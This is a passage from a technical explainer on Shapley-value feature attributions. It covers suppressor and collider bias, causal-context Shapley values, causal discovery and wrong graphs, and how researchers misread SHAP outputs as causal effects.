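| Glucose | 0.61 |
| Both | 0.02 |

The reading alone is alarming, but the breakfast accounts for it. These four numbers are the coalition values in a conditional Shapley calculation for an ideal model, and the shares are

$$\phi_C = \tfrac12(0.15 - 0.15) + \tfrac12(0.02 - 0.61) \approx -0.30, \qquad \phi_G = \tfrac12(0.61 - 0.15) + \tfrac12(0.02 - 0.15) \approx 0.17 .$$

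The first bracket for breakfast is zero for every patient, because breakfast and diabetes are unrelated. Breakfast's whole share comes from the second bracket, where the glucose reading is already known. For a fixed reading, the probability of diabetes always falls as carbohydrates increase, since $C$ enters the second formula with a minus sign. If the same reading of 140 had followed a breakfast with $C = 20$, diabetes would be almost certain and breakfast's share would be +0.19. Someone who plotted these shares against carbohydrates would see a downward slope and might conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

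The error arises for the same reason that good cooking and bad streets are linked among restaurants that survived ten years. A better model would not remove the error, because the shares above already use the exact probabilities.

### Weights on a channel that carries only noise

Brain researchers met the problem earlier in a simpler form. They train linear classifiers on recordings from many channels, such as electrodes on the scalp. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained why a channel can get a large weight even if the brain process under study doesn't show up in it. Many researchers had taken a large weight as a sign that it does. Suppose one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal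 perfectly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The second channel gets as large a weight as the first even though it contains none of the signal.

The second way an unrelated feature can receive credit is by acting as a suppressor, a feature that improves prediction by removing noise from another feature. Breakfast does this in the glucose example, where the ideal model subtracts $0.4C$ from the reading.

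A suppressor can get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the two classes differ in the average of channel $x_1$ but not in that of $x_2$. Within each class, $x_2$ has a variance of 0.15 and a covariance with $x_1$ of −0.30. The best linear classifier uses $x_1 + 2x_2$, which gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of $x_1$. Including $x_2$ raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the class label from 0.83 to 0.92. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

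The proposed remedy is to report each channel's covariance with the classifier's output instead of its weight. For $x_2$, this covariance is $-0.30 + 2 \times 0.15 = 0$, which is correct.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, asked which explanation methods make the same mistake. They derived formulas for about a dozen methods on one problem. Feature $x_1$ is the class label, −1 or 1, plus noise with standard deviation $s_1$. Feature $x_2$ is pure noise with standard deviation $s_2$, and the two noises have correlation $c$. Up to a scaling factor $\alpha$, the best linear model has weights 1 and $-c s_1/s_2$, and the marginal Shapley value of the suppressor is

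$$\phi_2 = -\alpha\, c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\,x_2 .$$

This term is zero for every case only if the noises are uncorrelated. The conditional value contains half of this term plus another that depends on $x_1$, so the suppressor's share also changes with the value of the informative feature. The suppressor also receives credit from permutation importance, which shuffles a feature and measures the loss of accuracy, and from LIME, which fits a simple model around the case being explained.

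Four measures gave the suppressor exactly zero. One was the covariance remedy, and two others used the model's average output among cases with a given value of the feature. The fourth was a Shapley calculation that divides up the explained variance using a single fitted model. When the model was refitted for each coalition, this calculation credited the suppressor again. Wilming and colleagues attribute the four zeros to the measures' use of correlations in the data, but that cannot be the whole reason, because conditional Shapley values also use the correlations and still credit the suppressor. The four measures also all rely on how each feature relates to the output or the outcome when no other feature is known.

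### Scoring each feature alone

An obvious way to avoid collider bias is therefore to score features one at a time, with

$$E[Y \mid X_j = x_j] - E[Y] .$$

For the patient above, breakfast scores 0 and glucose scores 0.46. The breakfast score does not condition on the glucose reading, so no false association appears.

A drawback of scoring each feature alone is that it can miss features that matter only in combination. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with $Y = X_1X_2$. Suppose the two features are independent with mean zero, and take the case $(2, 3)$, where the outcome is 6. The expected outcome is $2 \times 0 = 0$ if only $X_1 = 2$ is known and $0 \times 3 = 0$ if only $X_2 = 3$ is known, so both scores are zero. Conditional Shapley gives each feature 3, because $v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = 0$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 6$. The zero scores depend on the means. If $X_2$ averaged 1 instead, the score of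 $X_1$ would be 2.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, propose a general rule called the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives nonzero attributions only to features that are individually associated with the outcome. They consider it necessary for most of the purposes people use explanations for. The rule correctly gives breakfast no credit, but it wrongly requires zero credit for both inputs of the XOR function, which together determine the output completely even though each alone is independent of it.

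XOR also shows why no rule based on the data alone can determine whether a feature deserves credit. Suppose that in one process $X_1$ and $X_2$ are fair coin flips and $Y$ is their XOR, while in another $X_1$ and $Y$ are the coin flips and $X_2$ is their XOR. Both processes produce data with the same distribution. $X_1$ deserves credit in the first because it helps to produce the outcome, but in the second it is a suppressor like breakfast and only distorts $X_2$ as a measurement of $Y$.

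### Intervening on the context

Martin and Haufe's solution is to keep the combinations of features but change how the calculation treats the features already in the coalition, which they call the context. In causal-context Shapley values, or cc-Shapley values, one observes the feature under study and intervenes on the context:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Bigl( E[Y \mid X_j = x_j,\, do(X_S = x_S)] - E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] \Bigr) .$$

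Suppose an infusion holds the patient's glucose at 140. The reading then depends on neither breakfast nor diabetes, so learning what the patient ate reveals nothing about the disease. In the graph, the intervention removes both arrows into glucose. A variable with no incoming arrows cannot be a collider, so intervening on the context never opens a path between a feature and the outcome. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature with no open path to the outcome when nothing else is known gets zero credit in every context, and therefore zero overall.

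Glucose's score is still 0.17. Nothing in the graph affects breakfast, so setting breakfast is equivalent to observing it, and the calculation for glucose does not change. The breakfast record still makes the glucose reading more informative, but this now counts towards glucose's score.

The table compares the methods for this patient. The first four rows explain an ideal model that returns the exact probability of diabetes, and the last two concern the disease itself.

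| Shapley values | Breakfast | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | −0.30 | 0.17 |
| Marginal | −0.39 | 0.26 |
| Causal | −0.35 | 0.23 |
| Asymmetric, causes first | 0 | −0.13 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | 0.17 |

Causal Shapley values give breakfast a large negative share even though they use the correct graph. If glucose is already set to 140, setting breakfast to 100 lowers the model's output, because the model subtracts breakfast from the reading. The zeros from do-Shapley values are correct but don't help with a diagnosis.

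Asymmetric values also give breakfast zero, since breakfast joins before glucose. Martin and Haufe object to how these values treat chains. If $X$ affects $Y$ through $M$, $X$ joins first and gets credit for all the information it carries about $Y$. If $Y$ affects $X$ through $M$, $M$ joins first and $X$ gets nothing, although it may be just as informative. The cc-Shapley value of $X$ is half its single-feature score in both chains. Whether that is an advantage depends on the purpose, because someone who can observe $M$ has no use for $X$ in either chain.

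The cc-Shapley values distinguish the two XOR processes, which no method based on the data alone could do. For a case with $Y = 1$, each input gets 1/4 if the inputs produce the outcome. If $X_2$ is instead the distorted measurement, $X_2$ still gets 1/4 but $X_1$ gets zero.

### Random systems, body mass and proteins

Martin and Haufe first measured how much observing the context distorts a feature's importance. They generated 3,000 random linear systems, each with eight features and an outcome, and drew 30,000 samples from each. In every system, they compared the regression coefficient of $X_1$ without any context, with $X_2$ observed, and with $X_2$ set by intervention. When $X_2$ acted almost entirely as a collider between $X_1$ and the outcome, observing $X_2$ usually moved the coefficient far from its value without context, while setting $X_2$ left it unchanged.

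The second half of that result follows from the definition, because setting a pure collider has no effect on the variables that cause it. The experiment is more informative about estimation, because an algorithm inferred the causal graphs from the data and the coefficients still matched the theory. But the simulation suited the algorithm, which relies on linear relations and noise that isn't normally distributed. The comparison also involved only one feature in the context of one other, so it did not test complete cc-Shapley values.

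The next test used a larger diabetes example, in which the patient did fast. The features are body mass index (BMI), glucose and average blood sugar. A higher BMI raises the risk of diabetes, but conditional Shapley values gave a high BMI a negative share. BMI and diabetes both affect the two blood measurements, so both measurements are colliders. Only a third of the weight in BMI's Shapley sum falls on the empty context, and the other two thirds fall on contexts that contain one or both colliders.

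With cc-Shapley values, the share assigned to a high BMI became positive. No other feature affects BMI or diabetes in this graph, so the cc-Shapley value of BMI equals its single-feature score. A patient with a BMI of 35 has a risk of 27%, and the average is about 13%, so the score is 0.14. The result agrees with medical opinion, but Martin and Haufe made up the equations, and in one of them the glucose reading falls as average blood sugar rises. The example is therefore evidence that the method recovers a known pattern, but it doesn't show that the method would improve real diagnoses.

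The real-data experiment used protein measurements that Sachs and colleagues published in 2005, along with a causal graph. It included eight proteins, sorted each concentration into three levels, and treated the protein PKA as the outcome. Taken alone, a high level of PKC is slightly associated with a high level of PKA. The conditional Shapley values of PKC were mixed or negative, and many high levels of another protein, P38, also received negative values. Several colliders connect PKC and P38 to PKA in the graph. The cc-Shapley values preserved the slight positive association of PKC and were generally closer to the single-feature scores.

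This suggests that collider bias also matters outside invented examples. It is only weak evidence that the new values are right, because nobody knows the correct attributions for these proteins. We also can't judge the values by how close they are to single-feature scores, since the product example showed that those scores can miss real contributions. Martin and Haufe also calculated both kinds of value from a simulation they fitted to the data using the published graph. If an arrow in that graph is wrong, the error carries over to the cc-Shapley values.

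### Observed features and missing totals

The word "causal" in the name applies only to the context. The calculation treats the feature under study as merely observed, so its score includes every association it has with the outcome, whatever the reason. Glucose gets a score of 0.17, although lowering it would not cure diabetes. Martin and Haufe intend this, because otherwise no symptom could get credit for indicating a disease.

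Confounding can give a feature credit in the same way. Take a warm summer day in the holiday town, with the weather and the season as features. With no context, observing warm weather raises expected hotel occupancy from 70% to 82%. Once the season is set to summer, occupancy is 90% whatever the weather. The cc-Shapley value of the weather is therefore $\tfrac12 \times 12 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = 6$ percentage points, although the weather has no effect on occupancy. A nonzero cc-Shapley value means that a feature is connected with the outcome in some way, but intervening on it might still not change the outcome.

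The scores also need not add up to the change in the prediction. For the patient who ate a large breakfast, the probability of diabetes fell from 0.15 to 0.02, a change of −0.13, but the cc-Shapley values are 0 and 0.17. The only nonzero score is positive, so someone who saw the scores without the prediction would probably guess that the patient's risk was above average.

Martin and Haufe acknowledge giving up this property. An ordinary coalition has one value $v(S)$, regardless of which member joined last. In their method, the expected outcome for a pair of features depends on which one is observed and which one is set, so there is no single total to divide. The formula uses Shapley's weights, but his theorem about fair division no longer applies. This is a serious problem for a bank or hospital that has to account for a particular number, and a smaller one for a researcher who only wants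 to know which features are related to a disease.

The calculation also requires a lot of computation. To estimate one term, Martin and Haufe take a causal model, replace the equations of the context features with random draws, simulate new data, and train two models to predict the outcome, one with the studied feature and one without it. With ten features, there are 5,120 combinations of a studied feature and a context, each requiring its own model, plus about a thousand models for the contexts alone. In some graphs, setting a context is equivalent to observing it or has no effect, so no intervention needs to be simulated. Martin and Haufe did not study faster approximations.

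The method requires a causal graph and, in their treatment, mutually independent noise terms, which rules out hidden confounders. Each feature must also mean the same thing in every case. A glucose reading does, but a pixel may show a dog's ear in one photograph and grass in the next, so the method can't be applied directly to images.

### Is the suppressor's credit a mistake?

A defender of ordinary Shapley values can reply that the model does use the breakfast entry. Without it, an ideal model would put this patient's risk at 61% instead of 2%. The conditional share of −0.30 accurately describes part of how the model produced its prediction, and a doctor who wondered why the predicted risk was low despite a high reading would want to see it. Chen and colleagues defend marginal values for lending on similar grounds.

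The two sides partly mean different things by importance. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on a model's decision from its statistical relation to the target, and notes that people often assume an explanation shows the statistical relation. If importance means influence on the model's decision, the defender is right that breakfast is important. The mistake is to infer from the model's use of breakfast that breakfast is linked to diabetes.

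Haufe, Wilming and colleagues are not satisfied with this division because "using" a feature is ambiguous. Suppose a hiring test understates the ability of one group of applicants by 5 points, and a model adds 5 points to their scores to correct this. The model needs group membership as an input to remove the test's bias from its output. An auditor who saw a nonzero attribution for group membership could easily mistake it for discrimination and order the field removed. The model would then underrate those applicants by 5 points. The attribution was accurate, but the auditor also needed to know why the model used the field.

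Tests that delete a feature and measure the loss of accuracy don't resolve the ambiguity, since deleting a suppressor also makes predictions worse. In image classification, a model may predict a class from a watermark that happens to accompany it, or it may use the watermark to remove irrelevant variation. Wilming and colleagues point out that explanation methods do not distinguish these two uses. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Feature salience* that a feature's prominence affects explanations more than the information it carries about the target. If so, a watermark could receive credit simply because it stands out.

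The objection from Haufe, Wilming and colleagues therefore holds for auditors and scientists who use an explanation of the model to learn about the data. It is weaker for an engineer deciding which inputs to keep. The engineer should keep the breakfast field, so a cc-Shapley value of zero would be misleading.

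## What if the causal graph is unknown or wrong?

Martin and Haufe took the causal graph for their protein data from a published study, but few datasets come with one. An analyst without a graph can ask experts to draw one, try to learn one from the data, or proceed without one.

### Different graphs, same data

In the chain $A \to B \to C$, $A$ and $C$ are associated but become independent conditional on $B$. The reversed chain $A \leftarrow B \leftarrow C$ and the fork $A \leftarrow B \to C$ imply the same pattern, so independence tests cannot distinguish the three graphs. The collider $A \to B \leftarrow C$ has a different pattern, because $A$ and $C$ are independent until one conditions on $B$ or on an effect of $B$. *Trying to Outrun Causality with Machine Learning* (2022) tabulates a case of conditioning on an effect of $B$.

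Two associated features have no third variable to help orient the arrow between them. Suppose a clinic's model predicts a health risk from stress and insomnia,

$$f = 10 \times \text{stress} + 10 \times \text{insomnia} ,$$

where both features follow a joint normal distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.6. Stress may keep people awake, or lack of sleep may make them stressed. For a patient who scores 1 on both features, the output is 20 and the baseline is 0. The pairs below give the shares of stress and insomnia.

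| Causal graph | Causal Shapley values | Asymmetric values, causes first |
|---|---|---|
| Stress causes insomnia | (13, 7) | (16, 4) |
| Insomnia causes stress | (7, 13) | (4, 16) |
| A hidden cause drives both | (10, 10) | (10, 10) |

Every row uses the same data and predictions. A clinic that starts by treating the feature with the larger share would choose stress based on the first row and insomnia based on the second.

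### Learning the graph

Causal discovery tries to infer a graph from data. One of the oldest methods is the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It first links every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that are independent given some set of the others. Next it finds colliders and orients the arrows they determine, along with any others that follow. The remaining links stay undirected. In the clinic's data, stress, insomnia and the real health outcome are associated with one another whatever else is known, so PC would remove no links and orient no arrows.

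PC also assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones. Some newer methods drop this assumption, including *FoundCause* (2026), a neural network pretrained to infer causal graphs.

More data does not always remove the errors in a learned graph. On ALARM, a standard test network based on patient monitoring, *CasualSynth* (2026) reports that PC made 12 errors (missing or spurious links) with 1,000 samples and still made 9 with 10,000. In that run, PC could condition on at most four variables at once, a limit that extra samples do not change, and some variables had more than four direct causes.

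Success in simulations may not carry over to real data either. In many simulated benchmarks, variables later in the causal order have larger variances, so an algorithm can score well just by sorting them by variance. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) warns that such hidden regularities affect benchmark results, and that standardizing the variables can leave another in place. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,200 simulated systems, some based on real operations or scientific formulas, and adds public datasets as a check. No method was best throughout, and methods that did well on the purely synthetic systems often did worse elsewhere.

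Jonnalagedda and Baidya (2026), in *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, examined records of 2,901 American public companies over 31 quarters, together with an expert graph of how corporate actions affect financial results. For 40 of the 71 types of action, events were too rare to reveal an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. For some of the financial results, they conditioned on the other direct causes in the expert graph. Most of the associations that the experts considered indirect should then have vanished, but they persisted. An algorithm that relies on independence tests would draw arrows for them. The experts may have missed some direct effects, or there may be hidden causes, and the data do not show which.

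### Causal SHAP

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, combine causal discovery with Shapley values, so that the user does not have to supply a graph. The method works as follows:

1. PC learns a graph of the features and the outcome.
2. A second algorithm, IDA, goes through the fully directed graphs that fit PC's result and estimates the strength of each arrow by regression. Where the graphs give different strengths, Causal SHAP uses the mean.
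3. The strengths are multiplied along each path from a feature to the outcome, and the paths added up, to give the feature's total effect $W_i$.
4. The program calculates causal Shapley values $\phi_i$ from the learned graph. It draws each absent feature from a normal distribution centred on a linear prediction from its causes.
5. It multiplies each value by the weight $\gamma_i = |W_i| / \sum_j |W_j|$ and rescales the results to add up to the output minus the baseline:

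$$\phi_i^{\text{new}} = \gamma_i\phi_i \times \frac{f(x) - E[f(X)]}{\sum_j \gamma_j\phi_j} .$$

Taking the mean in the second step discards useful information. If the clinic's outcome follows the model's equation apart from noise, one unit of stress raises the risk by 16 when stress causes insomnia and by 10 when insomnia causes stress. IDA can instead report both numbers, which would show the clinic that the effect depends on the direction of the arrow.

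The last step can distort the shares even when the graph is correct. Take the model $f = 2x_1 + 3x_2$ with independent features, whose shares at $x = (1, 2)$ are 2 and 6 under all the main value functions. The effects are 2 and 3, so the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, and Causal SHAP changes the shares to about 1.45 and 6.55. At $x = (2, -1)$, the shares are 4 and −3 and the output is 1. The weighted shares are 1.6 and −1.8, which add up to −0.2. To make them add up to 1, the method multiplies both by −5 and returns −8 and 9, which reverses the sign of each feature's share. The weights also depend on the units of measurement unless someone standardizes the features first.

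Causal SHAP also mixes the model's output with the real outcome, because it explains the output with values $\phi_i$ whose weights describe effects on the outcome. Ng and colleagues prove that a feature with no path to the outcome in the graph gets zero. This holds even if the model relies heavily on that feature, and the other features then receive its credit.

### Do the tests show causal correctness?

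In the first synthetic test, smoking and stress both raise the risk of lung cancer and make people drink more coffee, while coffee has no effect on the risk. The PC algorithm recovered this graph from the data. Ng and colleagues used the ordinary SHAP values of smoking and stress, with coffee left out, as the correct answer.

| Method | Smoking | Stress | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5.22 | 0.25 | Left out |
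| Causal SHAP | 5.35 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Kernel SHAP | 3.24 | 0.36 | 1.95 |
| Conditional | 2.01 | 1.88 | 1.98 |
| Shapley Flow | 2.16 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Asymmetric | 5.94 | 1.91 | −0.08 |

Causal SHAP comes closest to the correct values. Its reported error of 0.0167 is labelled "root mean squared error" but is the sum of the squared differences for smoking and stress. Including coffee, whose correct value is zero, would have increased Causal SHAP's lead over Kernel SHAP.

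The zero for coffee follows from the theorem once PC has found the right graph, so the test mainly checks PC. It was also an easy test for PC, because smoking and stress are independent causes of both other variables. Both of those variables are therefore colliders, and together they determine the direction of every arrow.

The second synthetic test was easy for the same reason. Diet and sleep affect BMI, which affects both mental health and the risk of heart disease. The reference values for diet and sleep were 0.55 and 3.64. Causal SHAP gave 0.24 and 2.24, while Kernel SHAP gave −0.19 and 0.32. Causal SHAP was again the closest overall, but its values were well below the reference. The comparison left out BMI, the only direct cause of the risk.

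Neither test used a wrong graph. Ng and colleagues also did not compare their method with ordinary causal Shapley values, so the results cannot show whether the reweighting improves anything.

The experiments on real data used a study of irritable bowel syndrome with 31 features and one of colorectal cancer with 21. They added features to a model's input from most to least important and measured how well the model separated patients from others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

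| Method | Irritable bowel syndrome | Colorectal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal SHAP | 0.8594 ± 0.0227 | 0.6271 ± 0.0190 |
| Conditional | 0.8589 ± 0.0244 | 0.6243 ± 0.0132 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.8548 ± 0.0284 | 0.6263 ± 0.0149 |

The leads over the runners-up are 0.0005 and 0.0008, far smaller than the variation between the five runs. Even a larger lead would not have shown causal correctness, because methods score higher on this test for ranking good predictors first, and a symptom can predict a disease better than any of its causes.

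Tests on real data have a similar weakness when the reference values come from the assumed graph, as they did in Sun and colleagues' tests on census and wage data. If an arrow in the graph were wrong, the mistake would affect both the reference and DAG-SHAP, so the measured error could still be small.

### DirectLiNGAM

PC cannot orient an arrow between two variables on their own, but a method with stronger assumptions sometimes can. *DirectLiNGAM* (Shimizu, Inazumi and colleagues, 2011) relies on the two directions producing different patterns in the data when the noise is not normally distributed.

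Two coin flips illustrate the idea, although the method is for continuous variables. Let $X_1$ and the noise $e$ each be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $X_2 = X_1 + e$. The best straight-line prediction of $X_2$ from $X_1$ leaves the residual $e$, which is independent of $X_1$. The best straight-line prediction of $X_1$ from $X_2$ is $X_2/2$, which leaves a residual of 0 when $X_2$ is 2 or −2, and 1 or −1 when $X_2$ is 0. This residual is uncorrelated with $X_2$ but depends on it, so $X_1$ must be the cause.

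With more variables, DirectLiNGAM looks for one that is independent of the residuals of all the others and puts it first in the causal order. It subtracts that variable's linear influence from the others and repeats the search on what remains.

Shimizu and colleagues guarantee the right answer only if the sample is infinite and the data follow their model exactly. The model requires that every relation is linear, no chain of causes leads back to its start, the noise is not normal, and no hidden confounder links the variables. The clinic's features are jointly normal, so the residuals are independent in both directions, and the method would still return an order but with no evidence for it.

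Wang, Zhang and Fu (2023) explain a model of a tunnelling machine's performance in *Time series prediction of tunnel boring machine (TBM) performance during excavation*. According to Bucur, they used DirectLiNGAM to obtain a complete graph for causal Shapley values. If operators adjust such a machine in response to its readings, the variables may influence one another in a loop. The method's assumptions rule out such loops unless the graph separates earlier readings from later ones.

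### How much does a wrong graph matter?

Few studies measure how attributions change when the graph is wrong. No systematic test seems to have been published for causal, asymmetric or do-Shapley values, although *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* acknowledges that its techniques are sensitive to such errors. When Banerjee and colleagues shuffled their causal order, the top features kept their importance, but the correct attributions for those data were unknown.

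The closest evidence comes from a different kind of attribution. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) add up a model's rate of change along a path from a reference case to the actual one, and use a causal graph to pass credit back to earlier causes. They simulated gene activity and scored how well the method found the genes that drove the simulation. The score was 97.8 with the true graph. They then altered the arrows among the genes at the core of the process.

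| Change to the graph | 25% of arrows | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |
| Removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| False arrows added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |

Reversed arrows did the most damage. False arrows did little damage, probably because the method estimates each arrow's strength from the data, and the estimate for a false arrow is close to zero. Changes among background genes hardly mattered.

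Extra arrows are not always safe. Adding an arrow of zero strength can change asymmetric Shapley values, as the XOR example showed. A false arrow can also make a real association look like a causal effect. If a hidden cause drives both stress and insomnia, adding an arrow from stress to insomnia changes the causal values from (10, 10) to (13, 7).

In another related test, *CAFÉ* (2025) checks whether a trained model still depends on information that its developers tried to remove. With 5% to 20% of the graph's arrows corrupted at random, the accuracy of the ranking of influences stayed at 0.89 or above, compared with about 0.94 or 0.95 for the correct graph. The error in the effect sizes roughly doubled at 20%. Rankings may therefore be less sensitive than effect sizes to moderate errors in the graph, but in the clinic's example a single reversed arrow was enough to reverse the ranking.

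### Working with partial knowledge

The method of Heskes and colleagues needs only a partial causal order, but putting stress and insomnia in the same group does not express uncertainty about which one causes the other. The method has two settings for such a group, a hidden cause and mutual influence. Both give shares of 10 and 10, which are wrong if the influence runs in only one direction.

A more transparent approach is to calculate the attributions under every plausible graph and report them all. For the clinic, stress and insomnia each get between 7 and 13. Both features raise the prediction under every graph considered, but their ranking is uncertain. Listing the pair of attributions from each graph is better than giving two separate ranges, because the two attributions always add up to 20 and so cannot both be 13. Averaging the pairs would hide how much they differ across graphs. Ng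 and colleagues leave combining several graphs to future work.

Background knowledge is needed to keep the list of candidate graphs short, since there are 543 causal graphs without loops for four variables and 29,281 for five. The range covers only the graphs on the list. If all of them omit the same hidden confounder, they can all give the same wrong answer.

Sensitivity analysis deals with that risk by asking how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change a conclusion. It gives bounds on an effect instead of a single number, which *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2024) relates to the wider practice of partial identification. *Calibrated sensitivity models* (2024) uses the measured confounders as a yardstick. Let $\psi$ be the estimated average effect of a treatment after adjusting for all of them, and $\psi_{-j}$ the estimate with confounder $j$ left out. In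 the simplest version, the bounds are

$$\psi \pm \Gamma \max_j |\psi - \psi_{-j}| .$$

Suppose a discount appears to raise renewals by 5 points, and leaving out the most important measured confounder changes the estimate by 2 points. If hidden confounding shifts the estimate by no more than that, $\Gamma$ is 1 and the effect lies between 3 and 7 points. The lower bound reaches zero only when $\Gamma$ is 2.5. Someone who knows how the staff award discounts would have to judge whether hidden confounding could be that strong.

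*ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to divide the measured confounding among the variables responsible for it. This could help an analyst choose a standard of comparison, but the method assumes that no confounder is missing.

These bounds apply to a single effect. A do-Shapley value averages differences between coalition values, so if each coalition value could be off by up to 3, a feature's share could be off by up to 6. Bounds on a whole explanation may be too wide to use even when the bounds on one effect are informative.

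### Is a doubtful graph worse than none?

*Shapley Sets* (2023) cites the view that having to specify a causal structure is a major obstacle to using causal attributions. Making this step too easy is also risky, because a graph that an algorithm produced in a quarter of a second, as PC did for the bowel data, can look as authoritative as one based on years of experiments. Sarpong and Commey insist that a causal reading needs an explicit causal model and a correctly specified graph.

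Leaving out the graph is also a causal assumption, because marginal and conditional Shapley values each correspond to a particular causal structure when read as effects in the world. Janzing and colleagues can remain neutral about that structure because they explain only the program, but a clinic that wants to know what to treat has to assume one.

The clinic's example allows a rough comparison of the two risks. Suppose stress does cause insomnia, so the total effects of one unit are 16 for stress and 10 for insomnia. Ignoring the link and reading the marginal values as effects gives 10 for both, which is wrong by 6 for stress. Reversing the arrow gives 10 for stress and 16 for insomnia, which is wrong by 6 for each. The correct arrow gives no error. Guessing the arrow is therefore better on average than leaving it out only if the guess is right more than half the time.

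An expert may well do better than that, but an algorithm given only these normally distributed data cannot. The clinic could instead treat the insomnia of some randomly chosen patients and see whether their stress falls.

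## How often are attributions read as causes, and with what results?

A clinic that treats whichever feature has the larger attribution is using the attribution as if it were a causal effect. It is hard to know how often people do this outside published research, because most decisions based on a SHAP plot leave no record of the reasoning.

### Claims in business papers

Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, searched business research from 2018 onwards and found more than 700 papers that cited SHAP or LIME. They went through these until they had 150 that used one of the two methods to explain a model, and 91% of the 150 used SHAP. They checked each paper for evidence that its researchers understood the explanation to be about the model. If they found none, they looked for sentences that used the explanation to draw conclusions about the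 data.

They found clear conclusions of this kind in 63 of the 150 papers, or 42%, and ambiguous wording in another 15%. Papers in leading journals did no better than the rest. By their definition, 109 of the papers appeared in top journals, including 76% of the 63. This works out to clear conclusions of this kind in about 44% of the papers in top journals and 37% of the others.

The 42% is the share of papers that Ragodos and colleagues judged to have used explanations to infer marginal effects, meaning how the outcome varies with each feature. They note that marginal effects are descriptive and become causal only under further assumptions, such as that no relevant variable is missing, so the figure is not the share of papers that mistook association for causation. Some of the sentences they collected need only an association to be true, while others need a cause. The examples below paraphrase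 the wording they recorded, and the last column adds this distinction, which they did not make in their count.

| Use of the explanation | Typical claim | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | People with larger SHAP values for this feature are more likely to have the outcome | An association |
| Direction | These options have positive SHAP values, so we recommend them for their positive effects | A cause |
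| Ranking | SHAP ranks the features that are relevant to the outcome | Either, depending on "relevant" |
| Top features | Increasing the three features with the highest values would increase the outcome | A cause |
| Top features | Managers can monitor the most important indicators over time | An association |
| Policy | Policy makers should try to increase the features with high SHAP importance | A cause |

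A causal claim about the outcome is also a claim about the data, so the proportion of papers that clearly made such a causal claim could be anything up to 42%. The papers all came from one broad field, and their classification depended on how the researchers interpreted the wording.

Sarpong and Commey list three more statements that they say have appeared in applied papers, but don't count how often. One is that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's Shapley value. This is usually wrong even as a description of the model. For $f = 2x_1 + 3x_2$ at $(1, 2)$, the second feature's Shapley value is 6, but raising that feature by one unit raises the output by only 3. Another statement is that a feature caused the prediction. Sarpong and Commey reject this too, although Janzing and colleagues would accept a version of it, since a program's inputs do cause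 its output.

### Testing SHAP against known slopes

Ragodos and colleagues then tested whether explanations can support conclusions about the data even in easy conditions. They simulated 5,000 loan applicants with ten features and a lender that follows a linear rule. Credit score has the largest weight in the rule, being married has a small positive weight, and sex has none. They trained a neural network that predicted 86% of the decisions correctly, explained its outputs for 100 applicants, and compared the explanations with the true slopes in three ways:

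- **Directionality** is how often a feature's attribution has the same sign as its slope.
- **Concordance** is the rank correlation between the order of the features by attribution and their order by slope.
- **Relevance** is the proportion of the features with the $k$ largest slopes that are also among the $k$ largest attributions.

SHAP did no better than random numbers on sign and ranking, and worse than LIME on all three measures. The researchers repeated the test on 100 simulated datasets with independent features and no noise in the outcome, where the models were right 82% to 99% of the time. With more than 20 features, SHAP matched the sign of the slope less than half the time on average.

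These results are less damaging to SHAP than they sound. In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its slope times its distance from the average. When the feature is below its average, a correct Shapley value therefore has the opposite sign to the slope. If features are spread evenly around their averages, this happens half the time. Ragodos and colleagues give the same formula and conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable for inferring slopes. Their test refutes the interpretation that a positive SHAP value means a feature has a positive relationship with the outcome, which some of the papers they reviewed adopt. It doesn't test the more careful practice of plotting a feature's SHAP values against the feature's own values and looking at which way the points slope.

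The SHAP explanation for John, one of the simulated applicants, contains one apparent error and one real one. John has no late payments, and SHAP gives late payments the largest positive share. That sign is correct even though late payments count against an applicant, because having none helps him. John is also married, which helps slightly under the lender's rule, but SHAP gives marriage the largest negative share. No choice of baseline explains this. The network had learned a different rule that still predicted most of the lender's decisions.

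One remedy, based on the formula, is to divide each share by the feature's distance from its average. In a linear model, this recovers the slope exactly. In the loan simulation, it raised the average rank correlation from near zero to about 0.6. However, signs became less accurate for marriage and for having a cosigner, two features that depend on each other in the simulation. The result is also unstable for anyone close to the average, because the divisor is near zero.

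Other remedies helped less consistently. More accurate models gave better-aligned explanations, but even a near-perfect model's explanations got some signs wrong. Making the features independent improved most results, and so did replacing a network of 100 hidden units with an almost equally accurate one with only two. Averaging the explanations of ten networks helped LIME but made no significant difference to SHAP. On real mortgage records from Boston, dividing the shares significantly improved sign agreement for ten of twelve features. The benchmark for the Boston data was a published logistic regression, which might itself be wrong about causes.

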